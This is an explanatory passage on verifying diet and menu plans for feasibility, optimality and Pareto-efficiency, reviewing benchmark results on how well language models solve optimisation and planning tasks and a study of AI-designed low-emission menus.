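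*FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 optimisation tasks for language models, automates these two steps. For each task, a separate program checks every hard constraint and whether the stated objective value matches the solution. Only solutions that pass are then compared on quality. Because a checker that omits a constraint will pass plans that break it, the benchmark's developers ran each checker on solutions from the Gurobi solver, fixed any discrepancies, and asked 15 specialists to confirm that each program enforced the original constraints.

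### Why optimality costs more than feasibility

Testing feasibility takes little computation, even for a detailed diet. The formulation that Ahmadi and colleagues used has 38 food groups, 12 rows of nutrient data and 88 constraints, so a check takes 88 comparisons and fewer than 500 multiplications. Doubling the number of foods roughly doubles the computation.

A plan is optimal only if no other allowed plan earns more points. The best plan under the 26 kg cap earns 72 points, so the sample plan's optimality gap is 4 points. The values used to prove the 72-point ceiling, 19/3 points per lunch slot and 1/3 of a point per kilogram, also show where the sample plan loses those points. The plan uses all ten slots and all 26 kg, which are together worth 72 points. Each beef or chicken lunch earns exactly the value of the slot and kilograms it uses. A lentil lunch earns 6 points but uses 6⅔ points'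 worth, so the plan's six lentil lunches account for the entire 4-point gap.

Someone first had to find those prices, which is in general as hard as solving the problem. A program that could quickly check whether any feasible plan beats a given score could also find the best score quickly. The canteen's ten lunches earn between 60 and 90 points, so there are 31 possible best scores, and five such checks would find the right one. So we shouldn't expect to find a fast way to prove plans optimal that can't also be turned into a fast solver.

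If the solver stops early, it can only give a range for the gap. The 72-point plan and the ceiling of 73 found earlier for a 30 kg cap put the sample plan 4 to 5 points short of the optimum. On large problems the range can be wide. FrontierOR gave Gurobi an hour on one processor core for each of 900 large instances, with a median of about 40,000 variables. In 471 of them, Gurobi returned a feasible solution without proving it optimal, and the median distance between that solution and the proven bound was 24.3%. A plan that matches one of these solutions could still be well short of the optimum. A plan could also beat one, so the benchmark's gap formula allows negative values.

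Rejecting a plan is easier than approving it, at least once a better plan is known. The manager can check by hand that one beef and nine chicken lunches beat the sample plan, but checking that a plan is optimal may require working through a long certificate.

### Benson's test

The optimality gap can mislead a manager who cares about both satisfaction and emissions. Ten chicken lunches score 2 points less than the best plan under the 26 kg cap, but they cause only 20 kg of emissions, and no plan dominates them. The last step in the check is to test whether another plan dominates the proposed one, meaning that it is better on one objective and no worse on the other.

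Benson's test answers it by maximising the total improvement over the plan's own values. *Proper efficiency, scalarization and transformation in multi-objective optimization* (2019) gives the general form, which minimises the sum of the objectives while keeping each one no worse than in the given plan. For the sample plan, with $s$ for the points gained and $e$ for the kilograms saved, the problem is:

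$$\text{maximise } s + e$$

$$\text{subject to } S(x) - s = 68, \quad E(x) + e = 26, \quad s, e \ge 0$$

$$B + C + L = 10, \quad B, C, L \ge 0 \text{ and whole}$$

Because $s$ and $e$ can't be negative, the new plan must have at least 68 points and at most 26 kg. Adding the two equations gives $s + e = S(x) - E(x) - 42$. A beef lunch adds 9 − 8 = 1 to $S(x) - E(x)$, while a chicken or lentil lunch adds 5. Ten lunches therefore add at most 50, so the total improvement $s + e$ is at most 50 − 42 = 8.

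Ten chicken lunches reach that maximum. They earn 70 points and cause 20 kg of emissions, which is 2 points more and 6 kg less than the sample plan, so they dominate it. The points gained and kilograms saved also add up to 8 for nine chicken lunches with one lentil lunch, and for eight with two. In total, eight of the canteen's 66 plans dominate the sample plan.

Adding points to kilograms is arbitrary, but this doesn't affect the test, because the maximum is above zero exactly when some plan dominates the one being checked, whatever the units. The units do affect which better plan the solver returns. If the canteen measured emissions in grams, the saving would far outweigh the points, and the solver would return eight chicken and two lentil lunches, with 68 points and 18 kg. If each point counted ten times as much as a kilogram, it would return one beef and nine chicken lunches. A manager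 who receives one improved plan should therefore ask whether another would suit the canteen better.

A maximum of zero proves that the plan is Pareto-optimal, provided the solver is limited to whole lunches. The 31 kg plan of two beef, seven chicken and one lentil lunch passes this test. If the solver could use fractions of a lunch, it would find 1.5 beef and 8.5 chicken lunches, with the same 73 points and only 29 kg, and would wrongly reject the plan.

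The problem may also have no maximum. A food with a positive score, no emissions and no limit on portions would let the total improvement grow without bound. For a menu, this indicates that the formulation is missing a limit.

A second way to check a plan is the epsilon-constraint method, which optimises each objective in turn while keeping the others at least as good as in the plan. *Multiobjective Optimization Theory* (Ehrgott, 2007) attributes to Chankong and Haimes a theorem which implies that a plan is Pareto-optimal exactly when none of these runs can improve on it. For two objectives, this takes two solver runs instead of one, but the results are easier to explain. The canteen could score 72 points instead of 68 without emitting more than 26 kg, or emit 18 kg instead of 26 while still scoring at least 68 points.

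Both tests can become very slow as menus grow. *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes* (2012) notes that, for many problems with discrete choices, deciding whether a feasible plan is Pareto-optimal is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This can be true even when each objective is easy to optimise on its own. Suppose a canteen chooses one of three dishes on each of 20 days, with different dishes every day. It can maximise points by choosing the best-liked dish each day, or minimise emissions by choosing the lowest-emission one. But when both objectives count, about 3.5 billion combinations might dominate a given menu. Solvers can rule out most of them in bulk, but they are not guaranteed to do so in every case.

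### Pareto-optimal plans that nobody wants

A plan of ten lentil lunches passes Benson's test. It causes 10 kg of emissions and every other plan causes more, so no other plan can dominate it. But it earns only 60 points. If the manager requires at least 70, the plan fails at the fourth step, where the checker compares totals with limits.

That works only if the manager has stated the 70-point floor. Without it, ten lentil lunches are feasible under the formulation, and the domination test does not reject them. A dominated plan can also be better than one that passes the test. A manager who wants at least 65 points would prefer the sample plan, which is dominated, to ten lentil lunches, although eight other plans would be better still.

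### The trade-off a plan implies

A plan on the Pareto front may still reflect priorities that the manager doesn't share. Inverse optimisation can sometimes reveal those priorities by finding the objectives for which the plan would be best. In the canteen, the unknown is $\lambda$, the weight on a kilogram in the weighted sum.

A lunch is worth $9 - 8\lambda$ if it is beef, $7 - 2\lambda$ if it is chicken and $6 - \lambda$ if it is lentils. Ten lentil lunches are optimal only if lentils are worth at least as much as both alternatives:

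$$6 - \lambda \ge 7 - 2\lambda \quad \text{and} \quad 6 - \lambda \ge 9 - 8\lambda$$

The first condition requires $\lambda$ to be at least 1, which also satisfies the second. Someone who proposes ten lentil lunches is therefore in effect valuing each kilogram saved at one point of satisfaction or more. The same comparison for ten chicken lunches puts $\lambda$ between 1/3 and 1. A manager who finds the value implied by either plan absurd has a good reason to reject that plan, even though it is Pareto-optimal.

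The answer is usually a range, and seeing the same plan again doesn't narrow it. Ahmadi and colleagues prove this for linear programs. When a decision lies at a corner of the feasible region, a cone of objectives fits it, and observing the decision again can't shrink that cone. If a canteen served ten chicken lunches every fortnight for a year, we would learn no more than we did from the first fortnight. A new option might narrow the range. Suppose a supplier offers a fish dish with 6.75 points and 1.5 kg, which ties with chicken when a kilogram is worth half a point. If the canteen stays with chicken, the range narrows to between 1/3 and 1/2.

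No positive weight justifies the sample plan. It contains all three dishes, so they would all have to be worth the same, or swapping one lunch for another would improve the plan. But beef and chicken tie at a weight of 1/3, while chicken and lentils tie at 1. *Multiple objective linear programming over the probability simplex* (2024) turns this reasoning into a test for problems where the shares of several options add up to one, as they would if the canteen could serve fractions of a lunch. If some positive weights make all the options tie, every plan is Pareto-optimal and the test stops. Otherwise, a plan that uses every option is dominated, and checking a plan that uses only some of them takes another small linear program.

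When plans must use whole lunches, a plan with no suitable weight can still be Pareto-optimal, as the 31 kg plan is. *MultiObjectiveAlgorithms.jl* (2025), which describes a software package for problems with several objectives, uses the standard term "non-supported points" for such cases. A checker who relied on weights alone would reject all nine such points on the canteen's front.

### Tests on diet data

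People's real diets are rarely optimal for any simple objective, so practical methods look for the smallest change that would make them optimal. For the sample plan, that change is replacing the two beef lunches with chicken or lentils. The changed plan is optimal at a weight of exactly 1 point per kilogram, so the method would infer that weight. Inferring it this way means treating the beef as a mistake, and the changed plan earns at most 64 points, fewer than the original.

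Inferred weights can also be unstable. Four beef, one chicken and five lentil lunches imply a weight of 1, because changing the four beef lunches alters the plan least. If one lentil lunch becomes beef, the implied weight drops to 1/3. Shahmoradi and Lee (2019), in *Quantile Inverse Optimization*, give a similar example with two quantities, in which small shifts in two of four observations rotate the inferred objective by 90 degrees. To address this, they disregard a chosen share of the observations as outliers and return a set of objectives instead of one.

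To test their method, they built a diet problem from nutrient data in the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. They made up a set of preferences, solved for the ideal diet and added random noise to imitate inconsistent eating. Without noise, both their method and an earlier one recovered the original preferences. With noise, their method recommended diets much closer to the data than the earlier one did. This is fair evidence that the method copes with noise of that type, but the eater was simulated, and real people may not maximise such a simple objective.

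Ahmadi and colleagues used diets people had reported in the 2015–2016 round of the same survey. They chose 243 women aged 51 to 75 who had hypertension and either prediabetes or diabetes, with one or two recorded days each. The constraints came from DASH, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure. Every recorded day broke at least one limit, and 62% of days had too much sodium. The method therefore returned the closest diet that met all the limits, in a median of 3 milliseconds per woman.

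Even the closest diet differed substantially from what a woman had reported eating. It removed a median of 53% of her reported servings and added 7.8 others, mostly from food groups she had not recorded. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show that anyone would follow these diets. The results also give reason for caution when checking short menus. When the calculation was repeated on each day separately for the 217 women with two recorded days, the two results reached the same nutrient limits for only 14% of the women.

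Some methods try to account for differences between people. *You Are What You Eat* (2022) sorts daily diets into groups and infers a separate objective for each, on the view that even a diet that breaks the guidelines contains information about taste. This might be more useful for a canteen than a single weight, since one weight fitted to all the diners could fail to describe any of them.

### What blocks a check

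A missing portion size can stop a check at the first step, because the emissions from lentil curry with rice depend on how much of each is served. Sometimes a range is enough. If a lentil lunch causes between 0.7 and 1 kg of emissions, the sample plan causes between 24.2 and 26 kg and passes either way. If the lunch could cause up to 1.5 kg, the total could be as high as 29 kg and the plan might fail, so the checker has to ask the author for the portion size.

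When a dish is absent from the database, the checker can calculate its figures from its recipe or use those of a similar dish. If neither is possible, it helps to calculate the most the dish could emit without the plan failing. Suppose the two beef lunches were an unlisted house burger. The other eight lunches cause 10 kg, so the plan passes if each burger causes at most 8 kg. The manager may be able to judge whether it does without an exact figure. This method works less well for the optimality gap, because the solver needs figures for every dish that could replace the burger, including dishes the author never mentioned.

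Goals with no measure are harder to deal with, because they can change the verdict on a plan. The earlier rule against serving any dish more than six times would leave the sample plan only 1 point short of the best plan instead of 4. If the canteen had also promised its diners beef at least twice, no feasible plan would beat the sample plan, because two beef lunches use 16 kg and the remaining 10 kg allow at most two chicken lunches among the other eight. The sample plan would have looked careless only because the formulation left out these two rules.

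Past choices can reveal some of these unwritten rules. *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization* (2020) infers constraints rather than preferences from 100 daily records covering 26 foods. Without the inferred constraints, the diet with the least sodium had only three foods and included large amounts of fruit. With them, it had moderate amounts of six foods and looked more like the person's earlier meals. But a checker who treats a habit as a requirement may rule out a change that the diners would welcome.

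The DASH limits that Ahmadi and colleagues used don't cover total sugars, and median sugar content rose from 87 to 122 g a day in the recommended diets because the solver added fruit and dairy. If the manager wants meals that look appetising or suit local traditions, and nobody can say how to measure that, the checker should report those goals as untested, and a person will have to judge them.

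## How close to the optimum are plans that language models write unaided?

Several research groups have run such checks on hundreds or thousands of language models' plans, using problems whose best answers they already know from a solver or an exhaustive search. A program tests whether each plan is feasible and measures how far it falls short of the optimum. Most of the problems come from logistics, scheduling and travel, but they have the same structure as the canteen problem.

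On most of these tests, the strongest language models usually produced a feasible plan but found the best plan much less often. The gap varies with the kind of problem and with what counts as close. Each score applies only to the model version named with it, and developers have since released stronger models.

### Problems that come with all their data

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 200 tasks from ten areas of business planning, such as choosing warehouse sites, rostering staff and routing vehicles. Each task described a situation in words and gave all the numbers. The model had to return a complete plan in a single reply, without code, a solver or feedback. The Gurobi solver had already proved the optimum for every task, and a separate program checked each plan against every constraint and recalculated its objective value.

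| Language model | Feasible plans | Average quality of feasible plans | Feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 95.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 93.8% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 94.0% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 89.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 96.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 94.8% | 8.5% |

Quality here is 100% minus the optimality gap, so a plan that costs 5% more than the cheapest one scores 95%. Claude Opus 4.6 returned no usable plan 13 times, probably because it used its whole output allowance on reasoning. Those tasks count as infeasible.

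The averages combine areas with very different results. In production planning, where a factory decides how much of each product to make, 83% of plans were feasible and 57% were optimal. In facility location, where a planner decides which sites to open and which customers each will serve, 85% were feasible but none were optimal, and the median feasible plan cost 9.4% more than necessary. Tso and colleagues suggest that the language models relied on sensible rules of thumb, such as opening cheap sites and serving nearby customers. Those rules produce a workable plan, but finding the cheapest one requires an exact comparison of fixed costs, running costs and capacity.

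At the other extreme, only one of 120 crew assignment plans and 8% of project plans were feasible. Almost every project plan gave some tasks too little time. Tso and colleagues attribute this to a misunderstanding of how durations work. But six language models from three companies made the same mistake in nearly every plan, so unclear instructions about how to count time periods could also be the cause. Without crew assignment and project planning, GPT-5.2-pro's feasibility rate would be 81% instead of 65%.

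The replies also included objective values. For each language model, between 20 and 34 of the 200 values were wrong. The median error among the wrong values ranged from 4% for o4-mini to 21% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These errors are another reason to recompute a plan's totals.

### Which problems are hardest

The NLCO benchmark, introduced in *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of problem, with 43 types in three sizes and 50 examples of each type and size. The language models again received all the data and wrote no code. The reference answers came from solvers, and some may be only near-optimal.

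On the small problems, GPT-5.1 gave feasible answers 98.9% of the time and matched the reference value 90.9% of the time. On the large ones, 95.5% of its answers were still feasible, but only 57.2% were optimal. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest optimality rate on the large problems, at 60.9%. The optimality rate of Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, fell from 69.9% on the small problems to 25.5% on the large ones, even with its reasoning mode on.

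Large problems also led to longer replies. GPT-5.1 wrote about two and a half times as much text for a large problem as for a small one. Jiang and colleagues found that, across the language models, extra text improved feasibility up to a point, while optimality levelled off much lower.

The type of problem mattered about as much as its size. GPT-5.1 found the optimum in 94% of problems about sets, such as choosing the fewest groups that together cover a list of requirements. The figure was 75% for problems with whole-number or yes-no decisions and 58% for problems about routes and networks. Infeasible answers most often broke timing rules, for example by giving one machine two jobs at once.

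The objective also made a difference. GPT-5.1's plans were optimal 77% of the time when the objective was a simple sum, like the canteen's points, but only 56% of the time when it was a bottleneck, where only the worst part of the plan counts. A canteen would have a bottleneck objective if it tried to make its least popular lunch as popular as possible. One unpopular lunch would then give the whole menu a low score, however popular the others were.

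In its original form, the canteen's problem resembles the knapsack problem, one of the 43 types, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The canteen's problem is also small enough for a language model to list every plan, since it has only three dishes and ten lunches.

Language models may owe much of their success on small problems to listing every possible plan. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on ten types of problem at gradually increasing sizes. One was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. With few places, the models went through every possible trip and were usually right. Beyond a certain size, they switched to shortcuts such as always going to the nearest unvisited place. Their replies then stopped growing longer, and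 the trips got worse.

Even when Chen and colleagues let the language models use Python for calculations, but not a solver, accuracy fell as the problems grew. It also fell when the researchers added a few constraints that made the problem hardly any harder mathematically. Letting the models write code for a solver helped much more. In NLCO, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the large problems from 61% to 84%.

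### Problems where the options are hidden

A canteen manager may not have a complete list of dishes, prices and emissions, so the planner may have to search for them. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill with 281 trips to US national parks. The language model searches a database of more than 100,000 hotel offers and 67,000 flight offers while talking to a simulated customer, played by GPT-5, who reveals some requirements only later in the conversation.

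In one task, a customer wants the cheapest six-night stay near Death Valley in August for at most $1,400, and later asks for air conditioning and a hotel within 40 km of the park. Qin and colleagues searched the whole database and found 51 feasible packages, the cheapest at $1,062.60. They found the optimum for every task this way, without a solver.

Proprietary language models proposed feasible trips in roughly 70–90% of tasks, but only 20–60% of trips were near-optimal (in the top 5% or 10% of all feasible trips for the customer's stated goal). GPT-5 reached the top 5% in just over half of its tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about a third. When simulated customers asked the language model to double-check its recommendation, it made no significant difference for any of the seven models compared.

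Qin and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to shallow searches. The strongest language models made almost no errors with the search tools, and those that retrieved more offers tended to do better. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4 tried only two arbitrary dates for a customer who could travel any time in August, then booked a hotel for dates that did not match the flights. GPT-5 sampled dates across the month and concentrated on midweek departures, which were cheaper on average.

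Letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 write and run Python scripts raised the share of its trips in the top 10% from 57% to 66%. A script can query every date in a month and sort the results by price. Without scripts, the model rarely made more than 30 different searches, and when it did, it was less likely to find a top package. With scripts, it searched more and its success rate stayed high. This is compatible with plain Python failing in *OPT-Engine*, because a program can list every hotel and flight package in a database but not every route through many places.

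The drop after many searches suggests that language models also have difficulty combining information once they have it. In *AlgoWorlds*, Xu, Wang and Meng (2026) measured this difficulty separately, using newer language models. They built 120 problems of ten types and presented each one through two different sets of search tools. Each lookup uses up part of a budget, which covers the information needed to find the optimum but not everything in the database. Each problem has a single best answer, which two independently written exact programs confirmed. The language models could not use code or a solver.

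| Language model | Feasible | Exactly optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 38.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.1% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.8% | 26.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 64.6% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 48.9% | 5.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gathered enough information to work out the optimum in 90% of its runs. It found the optimum in only 42% of those runs, and in another 56% it gave a feasible but worse answer. About 85% of its misses therefore came after it had gathered enough information. In one case it planned a journey with less travel time than the best route but much higher transfer costs, which made the total cost 63% higher than the best route's.

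Given these results, shallow searching can explain only part of the gap in COMPASS. Finding the optimum requires a thorough search, but GPT-5.6 Sol often had all the facts and still chose badly.

Success again depended on the type of problem. Four of the seven language models solved every example of one type, which asks for the cheapest set of tickets that covers each requirement exactly once. None solved more than 1.4% of the transit problems, although the standard exact method for them scales better than the one for the ticket problems. A problem that is easy for a conventional algorithm can therefore be hard for a language model, and vice versa.

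### Is feasibility or optimality the main obstacle?

Tso and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is feasibility, whereas Qin and colleagues conclude that it is optimality. Both tests included Claude Opus 4.6, so the choice of models alone can't explain the disagreement. The tests also differ in their data sources, how their constraints interact and what they count as success.

| Test | Data | Feasible | Standard for success | Success rate |
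|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConstraintBench | Given | 65.0% (GPT-5.2-pro) | Within 0.1% of the optimal value | 30.5% (GPT-5.2-pro) |
| NLCO, large problems | Given | 95.5% (GPT-5.1) | Equal to the reference value | 60.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| COMPASS | Searched for | 70–90% (proprietary language models) | Top 5% or 10% of feasible plans | 20–60% (range across the test) |
| AlgoWorlds | Searched for | 97.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Exactly optimal | 38.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

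In COMPASS, the search tools help keep plans feasible. They can filter hotels by price, rating or cancellation policy, so many of the offers they return already meet some of the customer's requirements. A model that stops searching early can miss the cheapest package and still find an acceptable one. Some simulated customers also point out mistakes, and only the final proposal is scored. In ConstraintBench, the model has to build the whole plan itself in one attempt.

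Feasibility isn't always the main obstacle when a language model has all the data. GPT-5.1 also had all the data in NLCO, and its plans were nearly always feasible, even on the large problems. How the constraints interact probably matters more than whether the model has all the data. Most trips in COMPASS have seven or eight constraints, and many of these apply to a single booking, such as a hotel that allows pets. In crew assignment, moving an hour of work from one person to another can leave a task short of staff, unbalance the workloads or give a job to someone unqualified, so fixing one violation can cause another. The number of constraints also matters. In COMPASS, feasibility fell as constraints were added, and for most language models it dropped sharply beyond seven.

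The two conclusions also differ less than they seem to. Of GPT-5.2-pro's 200 plans in ConstraintBench, 70 were infeasible and 69 were feasible but not optimal. Without crew assignment and project planning, the feasibility rate is 81% and the optimality rate is 38%, which is similar to the pattern in COMPASS.

This suggests that a short canteen menu written by a model to meet one cap should usually be feasible. A term's menu with nutrient minimums, a budget and rules about repetition can fail in more ways, because changing one dish affects several limits at once.

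### What "95% of the optimum" means

An average quality of 89–96% can mean little, as the canteen example shows. Under the 26 kg cap, the best plan earns 72 points and the worst feasible plan, ten lentil lunches, earns 60, or 83% of the optimum. A plan picked at random from the 24 feasible ones would earn 92% of the optimum on average. The sample plan earns 94%, even though eight other plans dominate it.

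Other problems have a wider range of scores, so 94% may be more impressive there. One way to make scores more comparable across problems is to measure each plan against a mediocre plan as well as the best one. In AlgoWorlds, a chosen suboptimal plan scores 0, as do infeasible plans, and the optimum scores 100. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 75 on this scale and Qwen 3.5 Plus averaged 16.

Ranking plans, as in COMPASS, avoids the problem of a high starting point, but the standard then depends on the number of feasible plans. Only two of the 51 feasible packages for the Death Valley trip are in the top 5%, compared with about 980 of the 19,589 for another trip. In the canteen, only the plans with 71 and 72 points would make the top 10%, and the sample plan would fail.

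The success rate also depends on how strict the cut-off is. Averaged over the six language models, 17% of all plans in ConstraintBench were feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum, but 38% were feasible and within 5%. In facility location, the looser cut-off raised the success rate from zero to 23%. A 5% gap might be acceptable to a canteen manager whose satisfaction scores are rough estimates, but too large for a company spending millions on warehouses.

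Tests that require every part of a plan to be right produce low scores even when most parts are. In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set 120 shopping tasks, each with exactly one best cart. A coupon can make the total lower when the shopper buys a more expensive item, so the best cart doesn't always contain the cheapest version of each product. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 found 84.8% of the right products but got the whole cart right in only 54.2% of tasks. A cart with one wrong product may still be useful to the shopper, and the score doesn't show how much money the mistake cost.

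### Generating a whole Pareto front

A manager who hasn't chosen an emissions cap may want several menus that show the trade-off between satisfaction and emissions. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested how well language models can produce sets of trade-off solutions like this in *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization* (2026). Their problems have two conflicting objectives and 10 to 20 quantities to choose, all of which can take fractional values. The model had to propose 20 solutions spread along the Pareto front.

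A score for the set has to reflect both the quality of the solutions and how much of the front they cover. The hypervolume ratio does this by comparing two areas on a graph of the objectives:

$$\text{hypervolume ratio} = \frac{\text{area dominated by the feasible proposed plans}}{\text{area dominated by the reference front}}$$

The dominated area contains every combination of objective values that at least one plan equals or beats. Xu, Liu and colleagues bounded this area with a corner set beyond the worst values on the reference front by 10% of each objective's range. They computed the reference fronts with solvers, using the epsilon-constraint method. Infeasible solutions add nothing to the area. A ratio of 1 means that the proposed set covers as much area as the reference front.

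In the canteen, the front runs from 60 to 90 points and from 10 to 80 kg, so the corner is at 57 points and 87 kg. A menu of one beef and nine chicken lunches, with 72 points and 26 kg, dominates a rectangle of 15 × 61 = 915. The whole front dominates an area of 1,635, so this plan's ratio is 0.56. Three plans (all lentils, all chicken and all beef) together have a ratio of 0.64, and adding a menu of five beef and five chicken lunches raises it to 0.82. All of these plans are Pareto-optimal, so a low ratio can come from gaps between good plans as well as from poor plans.

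The ranges in the table cover five types of problem.

| Method | Feasible solutions | Hypervolume ratio | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, answering directly | 55–63% | 0.36–0.41 | 26 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, answering directly | 79–92% | 0.55–0.60 | 1.8 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3, writing and running search programs | 81–88% | 0.70–0.77 | 3.8 minutes |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 97–99% | 0.95–0.98 | 0.16 seconds |

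Most of GPT-5.2 Thinking's solutions were feasible, but they were far from the reference front. Writing code nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3's ratio, raising it above GPT-5.2 Thinking's. Xu, Liu and colleagues did not report results for GPT-5.2 with the same code-writing method, so we don't know how much it might have improved.

The best results came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model with 7 billion parameters. Xu, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it by training it further on 550,000 examples of each type of problem, with fronts that solvers had computed. Its prompts also included the best solution for each objective on its own, so it started with both ends of the front. The general-purpose language models received one feasible solution as an example of the format.

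This is good evidence that a small language model can learn to imitate a solver on a narrow family of problems. It is much weaker evidence that language models can find Pareto fronts without a solver, because a solver produced all the answers the small model learned from. Fine-tuning also brought no clear advantage over ordinary optimisation. When Xu, Liu and colleagues merged four answers from the fine-tuned model, which took half a second, the ratio rose to between 0.96 and 1.00. With the same time limit, conventional methods such as the weighted sum scored slightly higher on four of the five problem types, though 1–3% of their solutions were infeasible.

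The training also covered only convex problems, in which blending two feasible solutions always gives another feasible one. Problems that require choosing whole lunches aren't convex.

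## What happened when language models had to balance satisfaction and emissions?

In the tests described so far, every number that defined a good plan was available in the task or in a database. A menu that has to please people is harder to plan, because nobody knows how satisfied diners will be until they have seen it. Thomas, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *What can large language models do for sustainable food?*, gave language models this task and then showed the menus to several hundred people. Their Stanford study is the closest real counterpart to the canteen manager's request.

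The starting point was a 36-dish menu from an earlier experiment, whose designers chose from the most-ordered items on two British delivery apps in 2019. Nineteen dishes contained meat or fish, such as steak, pork ribs and chicken katsu curry. The other 17 were vegetarian or vegan, and many of them were rich in cheese.

### A direct request

The researchers prompted the language model to revise a menu while keeping it the same length. Emissions from "people's choices" had to fall by at least 75%, and the diners, who would be American omnivores, had to be at least as satisfied with the choices on offer as before. The model could use only ingredients already on the menu, plus tofu, lentils, mushrooms, chickpeas, eggs and cheese. It also had to avoid worsening cost, nutrition, preparation time or the number of animals killed. The researchers told the model that they would calculate each dish's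 emissions from its main ingredient alone.

Thomas and colleagues used six language models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no valid output for the menu task. The models that produced valid menus made every dish vegetarian or vegan by main ingredient, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet put bacon on its lentil burger and GPT-4o left the pancetta in a carbonara. Gemini 1.5 Pro's attempt kept the steak, the duck rolls and several other meat dishes.

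The researchers tested one of the vegetarian menus on diners. It was created by o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Orders from this menu caused 79% lower emissions than orders from the original, which met the target, but average satisfaction fell from 8.40 to 6.51 on a ten-point scale.

An all-vegetarian menu is the easy answer to this prompt. It removes the dishes with the highest emissions and involves no slaughter. Replacing beef with chicken would also have cut emissions, but more animals would die because a chicken provides far less meat than a cow. To keep some meat on the menu and still meet both limits, the language model would have had to estimate how many diners would order each of the 36 dishes and work out the averages. It can skip that calculation by removing all the meat.

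In other work, language models asked for sustainable diets also met the environmental goal but fell short on nutrition. *Ecological and nutritional analysis of artificial intelligence-based sustainable dietary models* describes diets that Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT and Grok each wrote for a healthy adult woman. All four diets had low ecological footprints but provided less than the 1,800 kilocalories a day she needed. Three also had too little vitamin B12. The evidence is weak because it includes only one diet from each system.

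### Splitting the task

Thomas and colleagues then used the language model to invent dishes and estimate how much people would like them, and a solver to choose the menu.

The language model first wrote 20 new vegan or vegetarian dishes from the same ingredients, each with a name and an appealing description. The researchers stopped at 20 because a restaurant may not be able to replace its whole menu. Together with the 36 original dishes, this made 56 candidates. The same model then saw only the dishes' names and rated all 56 from 1 to 10, according to the tastes of a typical American omnivore.

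In the last step, the solver selected 36 of the 56. There are nearly 800 trillion ways to do that. With $x_i = 1$ if dish $i$ is on the menu and 0 if it is not, and $p_i$ for its rating, the formulation is:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i=1}^{56} p_i x_i + \lambda\, d(x)$$

$$\text{subject to } \bar e(x) \le 0.25\, \bar e(x_O), \quad \bar a(x) \le \bar a(x_O), \quad \sum_{i=1}^{56} x_i = 36, \quad x_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

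Here $x_O$ is the original menu, $\bar e$ the expected emissions of an order, and $\bar a$ the expected number of animals killed for it. The first constraint requires the 75% cut in emissions, and the second allows no increase in animal deaths.

Both constraints depend on a forecast of what people will order, because a restaurant decides only what to offer, unlike the canteen manager, who decides how many of each lunch to serve. Thomas and colleagues assumed that diners would order higher-rated dishes more often. Suppose a restaurant offered the canteen's three dishes, and diners ordered them in proportion to their scores of 9, 7 and 6. The average order would cause 92/22, or about 4.2 kg, of emissions. If the restaurant dropped the beef, the average would fall to 20/13, or about 1.5 kg.

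An average of this kind is a fraction with the decision variables above and below the line, but a planner can still write the limit as a linear constraint. With $w_i$ for the weight of dish $i$ in the forecast and $e_i$ for its emissions:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i x_i} \le 0.25\, \bar e(x_O) \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \sum_i w_i \left(e_i - 0.25\, \bar e(x_O)\right) x_i \le 0$$

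Dishes with emissions below the limit can offset dishes above it, so a menu can keep pork and chicken and still meet a 75% target if enough people order the lentils.

The term $d(x)$ rewards variety. It is the negative of the similarity between the dishes on the menu, and its weight $\lambda$ was 100. Similarity is measured between pairs of dishes, so $d(x)$ contains products such as $x_i x_j$, which make the problem an integer quadratic program rather than a linear one. A planner could make it linear again by replacing each product with a new variable that must be at least $x_i + x_j - 1$ and at least zero. The similarity scores came from a program that finds matching stretches of text, a crude measure of variety in food. The menu built from o1-preview's dishes offers both chicken katsu curry and tofu katsu curry.

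That menu has 18 new dishes and 18 original ones. Ten of the originals contain meat or fish, but all the beef and lamb is gone. The researchers repeated the procedure with four other language models, and the solver dropped all the beef and lamb each time. All five menus kept the same seven dishes with meat or fish: chicken ramen, chicken katsu curry, pork ribs, roast pork belly, chorizo pizza, carbonara, and fish and chips.

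*LAPPI (2025)* divides the work in the same way for home cooking. A language model suggests five recipes based on a photo of the user's refrigerator and the user's mood. It then gives each ingredient a preference score and a calorie count, and a solver picks the best combination under a calorie limit. This example demonstrated the software's range, whereas Thomas and colleagues went on to test their menus.

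### Orders from eleven menus

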